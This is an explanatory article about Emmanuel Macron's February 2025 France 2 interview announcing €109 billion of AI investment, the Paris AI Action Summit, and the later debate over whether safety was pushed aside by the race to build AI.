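# Emmanuel Macron's television interview of 9 February 2025 and the €109 billion for French AI

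## The broadcast: channel, interviewers and occasion

On the evening of Sunday 9 February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced on the French public channel France 2 that €109 billion would go into artificial intelligence (AI) in France over the coming years. He called it the French equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that a group of companies had presented at the White House in January. The AI Action Summit, which France co-chaired with India, opened in Paris the next day.

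Most of the sum was for data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. One reason they cost so much is that the chips inside sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece, as Piquard (2025) reported in the Le Monde article *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*.

Most of the money Macron announced was to come from investors other than the French state. The technology site TechCrunch, in *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France’s answer to US’ Stargate* (2025), described the whole €109 billion as private investment, as did a committee report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Some of the first headlines were less clear. *France to invest 109 billion euros in AI, Macron announces* (2025), an early Reuters report carried by The Star, has a title that readers could easily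 take to mean that the state was paying. Reuters also wrote that France would announce the investments during the summit, so the interview was as much a preview as an announcement. English-language reports convert the sum to $112 billion, $112.5 billion or $113 billion, depending on rounding and the exchange rate used.

### Who broadcast it and who asked the questions

The journalists Laurent Delahousse and Palki Sharma Upadhyay conducted the interview. Delahousse is a longstanding presenter of France 2's weekend evening news. Upadhyay, who usually appears as Palki Sharma, was managing editor of the Indian news outlet Firstpost. *PM Modi, Macron to have 'very thought-provoking discussions'* (2025), a Firstpost interview with India's ambassador to France published the same day, lists her under that title.

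Photo agency captions name both interviewers. The Agence France-Presse (AFP) caption in *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France's answer to US' Stargate* describes Macron answering their questions in an interview for France 2 and for broadcast in India, and a Reuters caption in *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* (2025) gives the same two names. The day after the broadcast, *The challenges of AI* (2025), from France Alumni India, a network for Indians who have studied in France, pointed readers to a video of "President Macron's interview on France 2 and Firstpost". Indian coverage that cites Macron's remarks to Firstpost is therefore very probably quoting the France 2 interview, not a second conversation. It is less certain whether the two outlets aired exactly the same cut.

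The captions place the interview in the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall where the summit was about to open. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the AFP and Reuters pictures are both credited to Gonzalo Fuentes, a pool photographer whose images several agencies share. But the Associated Press caption in China Daily's *France to receive 109 billion euros in AI investment in coming years* (2025) gives the same location, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

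Evertiq's *Stargate on the Seine*, a short item from an electronics trade publication, says Macron spoke to TF1, France 2's main private competitor. This looks like a mistake. Piquard, AFP and the Chinese agency Xinhua, whose report China Daily ran, all named France 2, and Delahousse worked for that channel. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, published by the French technology newsletter Cafetech as the summit was ending, also placed the interview on France 2 on Sunday evening.

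An Indian journalist sat beside a French one, almost certainly because India was co-chairing the summit. According to the joint statement that the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) published on 12 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited France from 10 to 12 February and the two countries chaired the summit together. The arrangement gave each country a questioner and an audience. It also suited Macron's message about India, which he was courting as a partner for countries that prefer not to rely on American or Chinese technology.

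### What the interview covered

The government site Vie publique published the full official text of the speech Macron gave at the summit the day after the interview. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025) begins in French, and in it he tells the audience that he will then switch to English. For the interview, this account relies on press reports. Reporters picked the answers that mattered to their own readers and did not give the order of the questions, so the subjects below may not be in the order they were discussed.

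- **The money.** Macron gave the total and made the comparison with Stargate. According to China Daily, he said the funds would come from the United Arab Emirates, from large American and Canadian investment funds and from French companies. Piquard has him naming three of the French ones: the telecoms groups Orange and Iliad, and Thales, which makes defence and aerospace electronics.
- **Electricity.** Asked about the environmental cost of data centres and the power they use, he answered that French ones would be clean because the country runs largely on nuclear energy, and that France had electricity to spare.
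- **DeepSeek.** This is a Chinese AI company whose model had caused a stir in January. Macron said France had no plan to ban it for the time being.
- **India.** He praised the country's training of engineers, which he put at more than a million a year. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, quoted this from the Firstpost side, along with remarks on cooperation in defence and on the International Solar Alliance, a solar-energy initiative that Modi had launched.
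- **Dependence on others.** In the same coverage Macron said that France wanted to work with the United States and China but "to depend on no one". The usual name for this aim is technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and develop a technology without relying on foreign states or companies.

Much of this was a response to two events of the previous three weeks. The first was Stargate, which Donald Trump presented in the opening days of his second term. The companies behind it were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the American software company Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX. According to the committee report of the Assemblée nationale, the plan was to spend about $500 billion over four years on giant data centres for the next generation of AI. MGX was also an investor in the French plans, which Macron compared with Stargate.

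DeepSeek's model drew worldwide attention about a week after the Stargate announcement. The same parliamentary report described it as "supposedly" equal in performance to the leading American models while costing much less and using much less energy. That word fairly reflected opinion in early February, when DeepSeek's claims were still new. The question about a ban arose because the United States was restricting some Chinese technology. Macron told his interviewers that France did not share that approach.

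### The summit and its change of name

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. GZERO Media (2025) counted both as "safety" summits, although the second is usually called the AI Seoul Summit. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or people losing control of them.

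France called its own meeting an "action" summit. GZERO Media read the new name as a sign that European leaders felt a growing urgency to balance innovation with regulation, as they reconsidered what their early AI laws had done to competitiveness. Critics read it less generously. China Daily listed the programme's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. None of these titles includes the word "safety", though work on it could fit under trust or governance.

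The summit was also bigger and more public than a two-day meeting of leaders. A release from the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) describes a week that began with "Science Days" on 6 and 7 February, continued with a cultural weekend on 8 and 9 February, and ended with the heads of state and government, who dined with Macron at the Élysée Palace, the presidential residence, on the 10th. France Alumni India expected people from nearly 100 countries over the week, with 1,500 at the Grand Palais alone. The interview therefore aired on the last evening of the public events, before the leaders' part of the summit began.

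The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the early AI law that mattered most in Paris. It imposes more duties on riskier AI systems, and these take effect in stages. The first, including bans on a handful of practices, had applied since 2 February, one week before Macron's interview. According to Cafetech, France at first favoured regulating the sector, then fought hard against some of the Act's provisions, taking up the objections of the French start-up Mistral AI and its lobbyist Cédric O, a former minister responsible for digital affairs.

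Macron mentioned Mistral AI in nearly everything he said about AI that month. The Paris company makes AI models and an assistant called Le Chat, and many people regarded it as Europe's main competitor to OpenAI. Ataman and Quest noted in *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says* that Mistral prided itself on matching American rivals with less computing power, and that the arrival of the cheaper DeepSeek had put it under pressure. The investment plans also included Mistral's own data centre south of Paris.

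### Macron's other appearances that week

The France 2 interview came near the end of a busy period of publicity. VOA (2025), the American public broadcaster, reported that Macron would visit research centres on 4 February that were working with AI, and that France intended the summit as a "wake-up call" for Europe.

On Thursday 6 February, Richard Quest of the American network CNN interviewed Macron at the Élysée. CNN published a video of about thirteen minutes, *Macron promises to 'fight for AI'* (2025), and a written article by Ataman and Quest. Macron said that Europe was behind on AI, complained about its regulations and said that it needed to get better at finance. He also responded to Trump's threat of tariffs on European goods, which CNN put in a separate clip. Mistral released a new app the same day.

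The article does not give the €109 billion total, which was announced three days later. By then, several of the large pledges behind it were already public. Piquard dates the Emirati pledge to Thursday, the day of the CNN interview, Iliad's to Friday, and the first report of a large Canadian pledge to Saturday evening. The main new information for France 2 viewers on Sunday was the total and its comparison with Stargate.

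In the run-up to the summit, Macron also gave an interview to French regional newspapers, separate from the one for France 2 and Firstpost.

Macron's most widely shared contribution may have been a humorous video that he posted on social media on Sunday 9 February, some hours before the interview. It featured deepfakes of him, fake clips that other people had made with AI and that had been circulating for some time. *Deepfake videos of Emmanuel Macron dancing, rapping and acting emerge online* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, describes them. In one, Macron dances to "Voyage Voyage", a 1980s hit by the French singer Desireless. Another puts him into a spy comedy starring Jean Dujardin, and a third has him rapping in the manner of the French performer Nekfeu. Macron appeared between the clips in a suit and tie, said that they were pretty well done and had made him laugh, and then turned to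 the summit. He said that AI could change healthcare and energy, and that France and Europe had to be "at the heart of this revolution" to seize its opportunities and promote their own principles.

The video closed with a well-known parody of Macron as MacGyver, the resourceful hero of an American television series. "There, that's definitely me," Macron said. By Sunday afternoon the post had more than 73,000 likes on Instagram, and some commenters thought someone had hacked the president's account.

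## Macron's case: join the race and keep some rules

Macron gave his reasons for joining the AI race in several appearances between 6 and 10 February, none of which contains the whole argument. The steps below come from his interviews with France 2, CNN and the regional press, and from his speech of 10 February.

### The argument

Macron's case starts from the size of the change. Speaking at the close of the summit's first day, he called AI a tremendous technological and scientific revolution and said it would disrupt healthcare, energy, mobility and public services, among other things. His medical example was the work of Owkin, a French company that applies AI to medical research, and of researchers in Villejuif, a Paris suburb with a large cancer centre. Much of the case depends on this claim, because if AI were only a handy product, a country could import it the way it imports phones and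 lose little.

Macron also argued that Europe was behind. "We are not in the race today," he told CNN. Ataman and Quest put Europe's share of the world's computing power at 3 to 5% and reported that Macron was aiming for 20% of the world's data centres.

The argument depends on its third step. Macron told CNN that he feared Europe would become a mere consumer of AI and lose control over the technology's direction. The CNN article does not explain why consumers would lose control, but one reason is that whoever builds a model chooses what it is trained to do, who may use it and on what terms. Macron made a similar point to the regional newspapers, saying that either the EU was "ready to fight to be fully autonomous and independent", or the competition would shrink to the United States against China.

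So France and Europe had to speed up. In the speech, Macron promised to raise the number of data scientists France trains in AI from 40,000 a year to 100,000. He also urged European companies to buy European, as Peugeot and Citroën had done that day by finalising an agreement with Mistral. He argued that American, Chinese and Indian firms already prefer a good product made at home.

Macron looked to India as a partner. Tiwari's *A 'Third Way' in AI Innovation* quotes his remarks to Firstpost: "We don't want to rely solely on U.S. and Chinese AI models." He wanted language models, data centres and applications in both France and India, and he supported "frugal AI", meaning specialised models that use less energy. The partnership also made political sense. Sylvia Malinbaum, head of India research at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), said that Modi and Macron shared "values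 of independence and strategic autonomy". Macron did not intend to cut ties with the larger powers, and in the speech he said it was a pleasure to have the big American companies in the room.

DeepSeek made Macron's case more believable than it would have been a month earlier. If a Chinese company could get close to the American leaders cheaply, latecomers still had a chance. An Ifri analysis of DeepSeek's model drew much the same lesson, though it doubted some of the company's figures. It questioned an economic model built only on the race for computing power and suggested that open innovation could give Europe its own path.

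The "third way" Macron described had two weaknesses. It was about who owns the models and how much electricity they use, and much less about how safe they are. Its frugality was also hard to reconcile with so much spending on data centres. Piquard thought investments on this scale risked blurring the summit's message about frugal AI and looked more like a race for power against the United States and China.

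### What he told France 2 about risks

In his best-documented answer, on DeepSeek, Macron said he saw no sense in a decision to "ban a technology because of where it comes from", according to Storyboard18's *French President Emmanuel Macron rules out banning China’s DeepSeek* (2025). He added that for technology from outside Europe, "we look into it carefully if our sovereignty is at stake". The headline slightly overstates his answer, because he ruled out a ban only "at the moment", in China Daily's wording. His sovereignty test asks whether a foreign product gives someone else a hold over France, and a model could pass it and still be dangerous.

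For deepfakes, platforms and jobs the evidence is thinner, because the news agencies mostly skipped those answers. The longest list of topics is in Madan (2025), in *12 Visions of Emmanuel Macron on France Becoming an AI Leader*, a summary on the Indian data-science site Analytics Vidhya. It is a shaky guide. Madan names Canada, Britain and the European Commission as the summit's co-chairs, which is wrong, so the article is better evidence of what came up than of what Macron's words were. By this account:

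- On deepfakes and labelling, he wanted international rules covering misinformation, the identification of AI-generated content and copyright. He also spoke of a partnership between the state and companies to make sure that such content carries a clear label.
- On social media, he criticised the big platforms for doing too little about harmful content, and he thought the United States and China had some catching up to do with European rules.
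- On jobs, he said that AI should assist people at work and not replace them.

Macron's answer on jobs is consistent with the official text of his speech the next day, in which he called AI tools assistants that let people go faster and said that creativity remains human. Madan is the only source for the labelling partnership.

None of these accounts, including Piquard's report and Madan's twelve headings, mentions loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic misuse, such as help in making a biological weapon. Reporters leave things out, and only the recording, which France Alumni India shared, could show whether an interviewer raised either subject in passing. But if Macron had given either any prominence, somebody would probably have reported it. Their absence would also fit the view in *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, that he wanted to convey optimism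 and opportunity more than safety and risk management.

### Three audiences in five days

Macron said most about rules in the interview with regional newspapers, including Ouest-France and Le Parisien, published on Friday 7 February. "AI can't be the Wild West," he told them, according to the AFP translation in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Macron Says AI Should Not Be 'Wild West'* (2025). He said there had to be rules, and that France did not want AI at all in some fields because it did not want the technology "creating discrimination or mass control in our society". He hoped to reconcile rules and innovation through a voluntary declaration at the summit.

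He then warned of two opposite risks. Reuters and AFP both report them, so the balance between them is his own, though the agencies' translations differ slightly. In the Reuters text carried by Malay Mail (2025), Macron says there is a risk that "some decide to have no rules and that's dangerous", and an opposite risk if Europe gives itself too many. AFP's version doesn't include the word "dangerous" but gives more of his reasoning on the second risk, that Europe "parts ways with the others and therefore can't innovate".

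The balance is lopsided, though, because Macron names Europe as having too many rules but says only that "some" have none. For a European reader, this implies that the practical step is to have fewer rules.

He had been blunter the day before, when he talked to CNN about "killing some crazy regulations" and said that Europe should make its rules more business-friendly and "synchronize with the United States". He didn't name the regulations in the quoted remarks, and part of his complaint was about investment rules, which he blamed for sending European savings to America, so this wasn't a call to scrap the EU AI Act. But Malay Mail did count him among the leaders who hoped for flexibility in how the Act would apply to European start-ups. Trump was revoking his predecessor's AI safeguards at the time, so synchronising with Washington meant moving towards deregulation.

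The speech of 10 February, to an audience of investors, founders and officials, was mostly about speed. Macron promised a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy" for data centres and for permission to bring AI products to market, which Hallam (2025) reported in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*. The name refers to the cathedral, which France had rebuilt in about five years. Near the end of the speech he said, "Let's rush." He described the method as deciding, streamlining the procedures, putting somebody in charge and delivering.

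Macron's emphasis changed with the language he spoke. In the French opening, he promised to keep defending copyright, preserving human creativity and protecting children and teenagers. In the much longer English part, he mentioned regulation only briefly, saying he would return the next day, with the heads of state and government, to "smart regulation" and protecting the public interest. His other remarks on rules in English were about simplifying them.

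But at the summit, Macron also defended regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to a BBC quotation that eWeek repeated.

These statements can be compatible, since a person can want a small number of clear rules, the same across Europe, and quick permits as well. But Macron said most about limits to French newspaper readers and most about removing them to investors. GZERO Media traced France's turn towards a more business-friendly approach to late 2023, over a year before the interview. The case for simpler rules was also gaining support in Brussels. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters during the summit that "we have too much overlapping regulation", as Gulf Times reported.

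### Does a place in the race bring influence over safety?

Macron's fear about mere consumers was tested sixteen months later, in June 2026, when Trump cited national security and ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The National (2026) reported that the company responded by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Newsday (2026), Anthropic told the press that it did not think the security concern warranted such a step.

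In the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, asked what the French would say if they learned that their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, agreed with the comparison. He described Fable 5 as very powerful, potentially very useful and extremely dangerous, and pointed to the additional €650 million that the prime minister had announced that morning for France 2030, the state's investment plan.

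This strongly supports one part of Macron's case, because a foreign government had cut France off from the best models overnight and France had no say in it. But the exchange was about access. When Lescure called the model dangerous, he was thinking of its use against France or of France losing access to it, and he proposed a French and European AI as the remedy. Neither man asked for a say in how Anthropic tests its models or when it releases them.

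Macron did get a hearing that week, as host of the G7 summit in Evian. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced systems. The National reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, credited the United States with the unprecedented models and offered Europe's innovators and its growing market for industrial AI. These gave Europe some leverage as a good customer, even without a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) of its own.

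A new entrant could also make everyone race faster, as DeepSeek did. A Reuters report in Malay Mail described its release as "galvanising geopolitical and industry rivals to race faster still", and Macron's own announcement three weeks later was arguably an example. It's hard to see why a French breakthrough would slow the others down.

A national champion also changes what its government wants. In Cafetech's account of the AI Act negotiations, France took up Mistral's objections, which counts against Macron's case. France had influence over safety rules, and having a company in the race gave it a reason to use that influence to weaken some of them. Mistral is probably too far from the frontier to speed up AI companies in California, but a company that small also wouldn't give France much say over the race.

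Some people agree with Macron about the problem but want a different solution. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents a call co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner well known for his warnings about AI risk. It warns that countries that can neither build cutting-edge models nor get the hardware to train them "will have to choose between dependence and weakness". The call urges mid-sized economies to pool their efforts, which would add fewer competitors than if each country backed its own AI company. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that states could act as bridges between the major powers on security risks, a role that may not require a frontier model.

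On this evidence, joining the race is a reasonable way for a country to protect its access to AI. Whether joining also makes AI safer depends on what the country asks for once it has influence, and in February 2025 Macron was mainly asking for speed.

### What he has said since

His tone on competition hardened first. At the Adopt AI Summit in Paris on 25 November 2025, he called on public authorities and industry to support European systems. "We have to stop being naïve," he said, as Science|Business reported.

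In New Delhi on 19 February 2026, at the next summit in the series, Macron defended European rules against American critics. He said Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" but was a space for innovation that was also safe, and GMX quoted him as saying that "safe spaces win in the long run". A year earlier he had told an American network that some of those regulations were crazy. He now wanted to "shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India, B360 (2026) reported. He also still argued for a third way. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* quotes him as saying that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", meaning that it is not inevitable (*fatalité* in French). The most concrete protection he offered was for children. ThePrint reported that France was starting a process to ban social networks for under-15s.

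The first clear talk of dangerous models came at the G7 in June. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier systems could be dangerous, but he criticised the block on foreigners as nationalist, SecurityWeek reported. In his closing remarks he said regulation had to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might threaten digital security or society, according to Digi.no's *Macron*, a Norwegian agency item.

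On 9 November 2026 Macron held a meeting devoted to AI safety, with around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the big AI companies. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists the priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which resulted from the meeting, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", a phrase that would have fitted into his speeches of February 2025.

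*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. The shutdown promise addresses loss of control, which no written account of the France 2 interview mentions. The French state secured the promise from mostly American companies, which suggests that its power to convene counted for at least as much as its place in the race. That same week, Macron called for a ban on AI wherever it threatens children (Euronews, *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children*, 2026).

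On 2 December the presidency announced a European public-private venture for research on sovereign AI, in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). A day later Macron was still calling for more public and private investment to keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies not to replace junior employees with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He sounded much more worried than he had in his 2025 assurance about helpful assistants.

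## The objection that safety was pushed aside

Critics of the Paris summit said governments had spent the week competing for investment and neglected the dangers of AI. Almost all were responding to the summit as a whole or to a leaked draft of its declaration, and few mentioned Macron's interview. They made three claims that need different evidence: that the summit left out the most severe risks, that funding announcements displaced discussion of rules, and that racing to build AI makes it less safe.

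### What the critics said

Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that the science pointed to major risks, and that these were close enough that world leaders should take them much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added, as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Nukta's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* reported that he had told AFP shortly before the summit that AI systems needed "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm to humans, especially as their use in weapons became more likely.

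Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He complained of "appeasing words that lack substance", as Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025), and his institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, similarly argued in *Paris AI Summit Train Wreck* that the draft would achieve little and "let too many people off the hook".

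Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, though Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* opens by thanking the French government. He wanted the next summit to focus on AI's risks, the economic upheaval it would bring and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". The last is an argument for racing to develop AI, and Anthropic is one of the companies competing. Amodei agreed with Bengio that leaders were too relaxed, but not necessarily that they should slow down.

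Some critics cared more about harms that already exist. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told Davies that the declaration did not deal adequately with real-world risks and harms. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

### What the summit left out

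The critics could point to the International AI Safety Report, which scientists had prepared under Bengio's direction and published on 29 January 2025. It was supposed to inform the discussions in Paris. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, describes a team of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, France was among the countries that supported the report.

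The 298-page report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It concludes that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may waste effort if they act early on thin evidence but may be unprepared if they wait for proof.

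Bengio presented the findings at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February, the day Macron told CNN that Europe was not in the race. According to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), he warned that a frantic race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects. Transformer complained that the organisers had pushed the report into a side event while executives took the main stage.

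The leaders' declaration of 11 February does not mention the report. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long. The signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" (broadly, false and misleading content) and to continue work on transparency. The word "safe" also appears in lists of qualities that AI should have, alongside "inclusive" and "ethical".

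A footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) limits the text to civilian uses of AI, as at earlier summits. Even a much stronger declaration would therefore not have addressed Russell's concern about weapons.

The critics' best evidence is what governments had already promised. At Bletchley Park, countries including France had warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control". In Seoul, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the declaration dated 30 January and noted that it contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. The final text didn't add any thresholds. A lost year mattered a good deal to those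 who expected very capable AI soon. Amodei had said in January that he expected human-level AI by 2027.

Some commentators approved of the omission. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* called the risks in question far-fetched and speculative. Writing from Oxford, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats in *The Paris AI Summit*, though they too considered the summit a missed opportunity. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

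These writers agree with Bengio and Russell about what happened but not about whether it was bad. Bouverot's position is the hardest to defend. The International AI Safety Report did not show that catastrophe was certain, but it gave governments no grounds for treating the question as closed. Macron's government has since moved towards the critics. The Paris Call of November 2026 includes a request for a common way to evaluate frontier models, which is close to what participants at the Seoul summit had wanted from the Paris summit.

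### Whether the money displaced the rules

Several commentators contrasted the €109 billion with the summit's lack of safety content. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that Macron had used the summit to promote the investment and pitch French technology, while "you had to squint" to find anything about safety. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, welcomed the money but said it should not overshadow the summit's failures. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the event "a successful fundraiser".

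The interview cannot have pushed safety out of the declaration, because the text was ready before Macron spoke. The draft of 30 January matches the final version almost word for word. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), all the EU delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, three days before Macron announced the total on France 2.

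Safety does seem to have received less attention than investment. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built at home than in discussing safety. OpenAI was a partner in Stargate and had its own reasons to talk about data centres, which may have influenced those conversations. But the public events had a similar emphasis. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Davies compared the atmosphere to a tech fair, with a DJ closing the first day.

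The money and the weak text probably both came about because France wanted the summit to show that the country was open for business. If Macron had never announced a figure, the safety paragraph would almost certainly have been just as short.

### The refusals to sign, and Vance's opposite complaint

The official list of 11 February has 60 signatories, of which 58 are countries, including China, India and the Vatican, and the other two are the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, perhaps because some signatories joined later.

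Britain and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, explained the British government's reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

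This explanation resembles the safety critics' complaint. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

The American government did not say exactly why it refused to sign the declaration. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* cited reports that American officials had concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". A week earlier, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

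JD Vance, the American vice president, gave a broader reason in his speech to the summit on 11 February, which The Spectator published as *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He opened by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about opportunity, and he thought that gatherings like this one were often "too risk-averse". He warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

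Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for "policing so-called misinformation", CBS News reported. IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* reports that he also said the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, burdened smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs", and that some were leaving the European market because of it. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

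Vance conceded that his approach did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", The Daily Signal reported. He also argued against cheap technology from authoritarian states on security grounds, saying that partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported.

Neither of the laws Vance singled out is about the safety of AI models. Small companies have reason to complain about the cost of privacy paperwork, but that is weak evidence that testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities would ruin an industry. Macron, who had talked about "crazy regulations" five days earlier, was in an awkward position between Vance and the safety researchers.

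### The French reply: trust, and a new institute

France could answer that the programme included safety under the theme of trust. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios she was confident that important discussions about safety were taking place, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. During the science days on 7 February, French agencies also presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems and recommended ways to reduce them, according to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

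The main evidence against this objection was INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. She said it would help France understand AI models so that people could use them with confidence, Indiplomacy reported. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, leads it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

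INESIA has four members: ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the digital-regulation unit PEReN, and the national testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, so the institute had experience to draw on. But Campus France described its mission as bringing together bodies "already in existence", and putting existing teams under a new name adds capacity only if someone pays for more staff.

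The government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) describes INESIA as a first in Europe. That claim can be defended only if "Europe" means the European Union, since Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

The safety funding that has become visible since then is modest. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme in October 2026 on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. This money is not part of INESIA's budget, and comparing it with the mostly private €109 billion would be unfair, but a programme of this size could not pay for much computing power of its own.

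Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA had published its first work on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. It describes France as far behind the United States and China in making models and as trying to gain influence in safety instead. In 2025, Macron had argued almost the reverse, that France had to secure a place in the AI race first.

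### Can a country catch up quickly and still enforce limits?

The claim that racing itself weakens safety does not depend on what any summit declared. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to shorten its tests, and a government with a national champion, such as France with Mistral, has a reason not to insist on them. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. Transformer called this a collective action problem that only international agreements could solve.

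Amodei's remark about democracies points to the usual answer, that a cautious country which drops out leaves the technology to less cautious ones. This is a serious argument for the United States, whose companies lead, but a weaker one for France, which was too far behind in 2025 for its restraint to give another country the lead.

The dispute continued at the next summit. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" was again missing from the title. Russell, who attended, told AFP that the heads of the big AI companies were in an "arms race" that risked wiping out humanity. He said they understood the danger, and he called on governments to pull the brakes (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

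In November 2025 France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. The duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a longer delay, until as late as December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. Supporters of a delay could argue that the technical standards companies needed were late. Even so, France was asking to postpone limits it had already agreed to while it was trying to speed up AI development.

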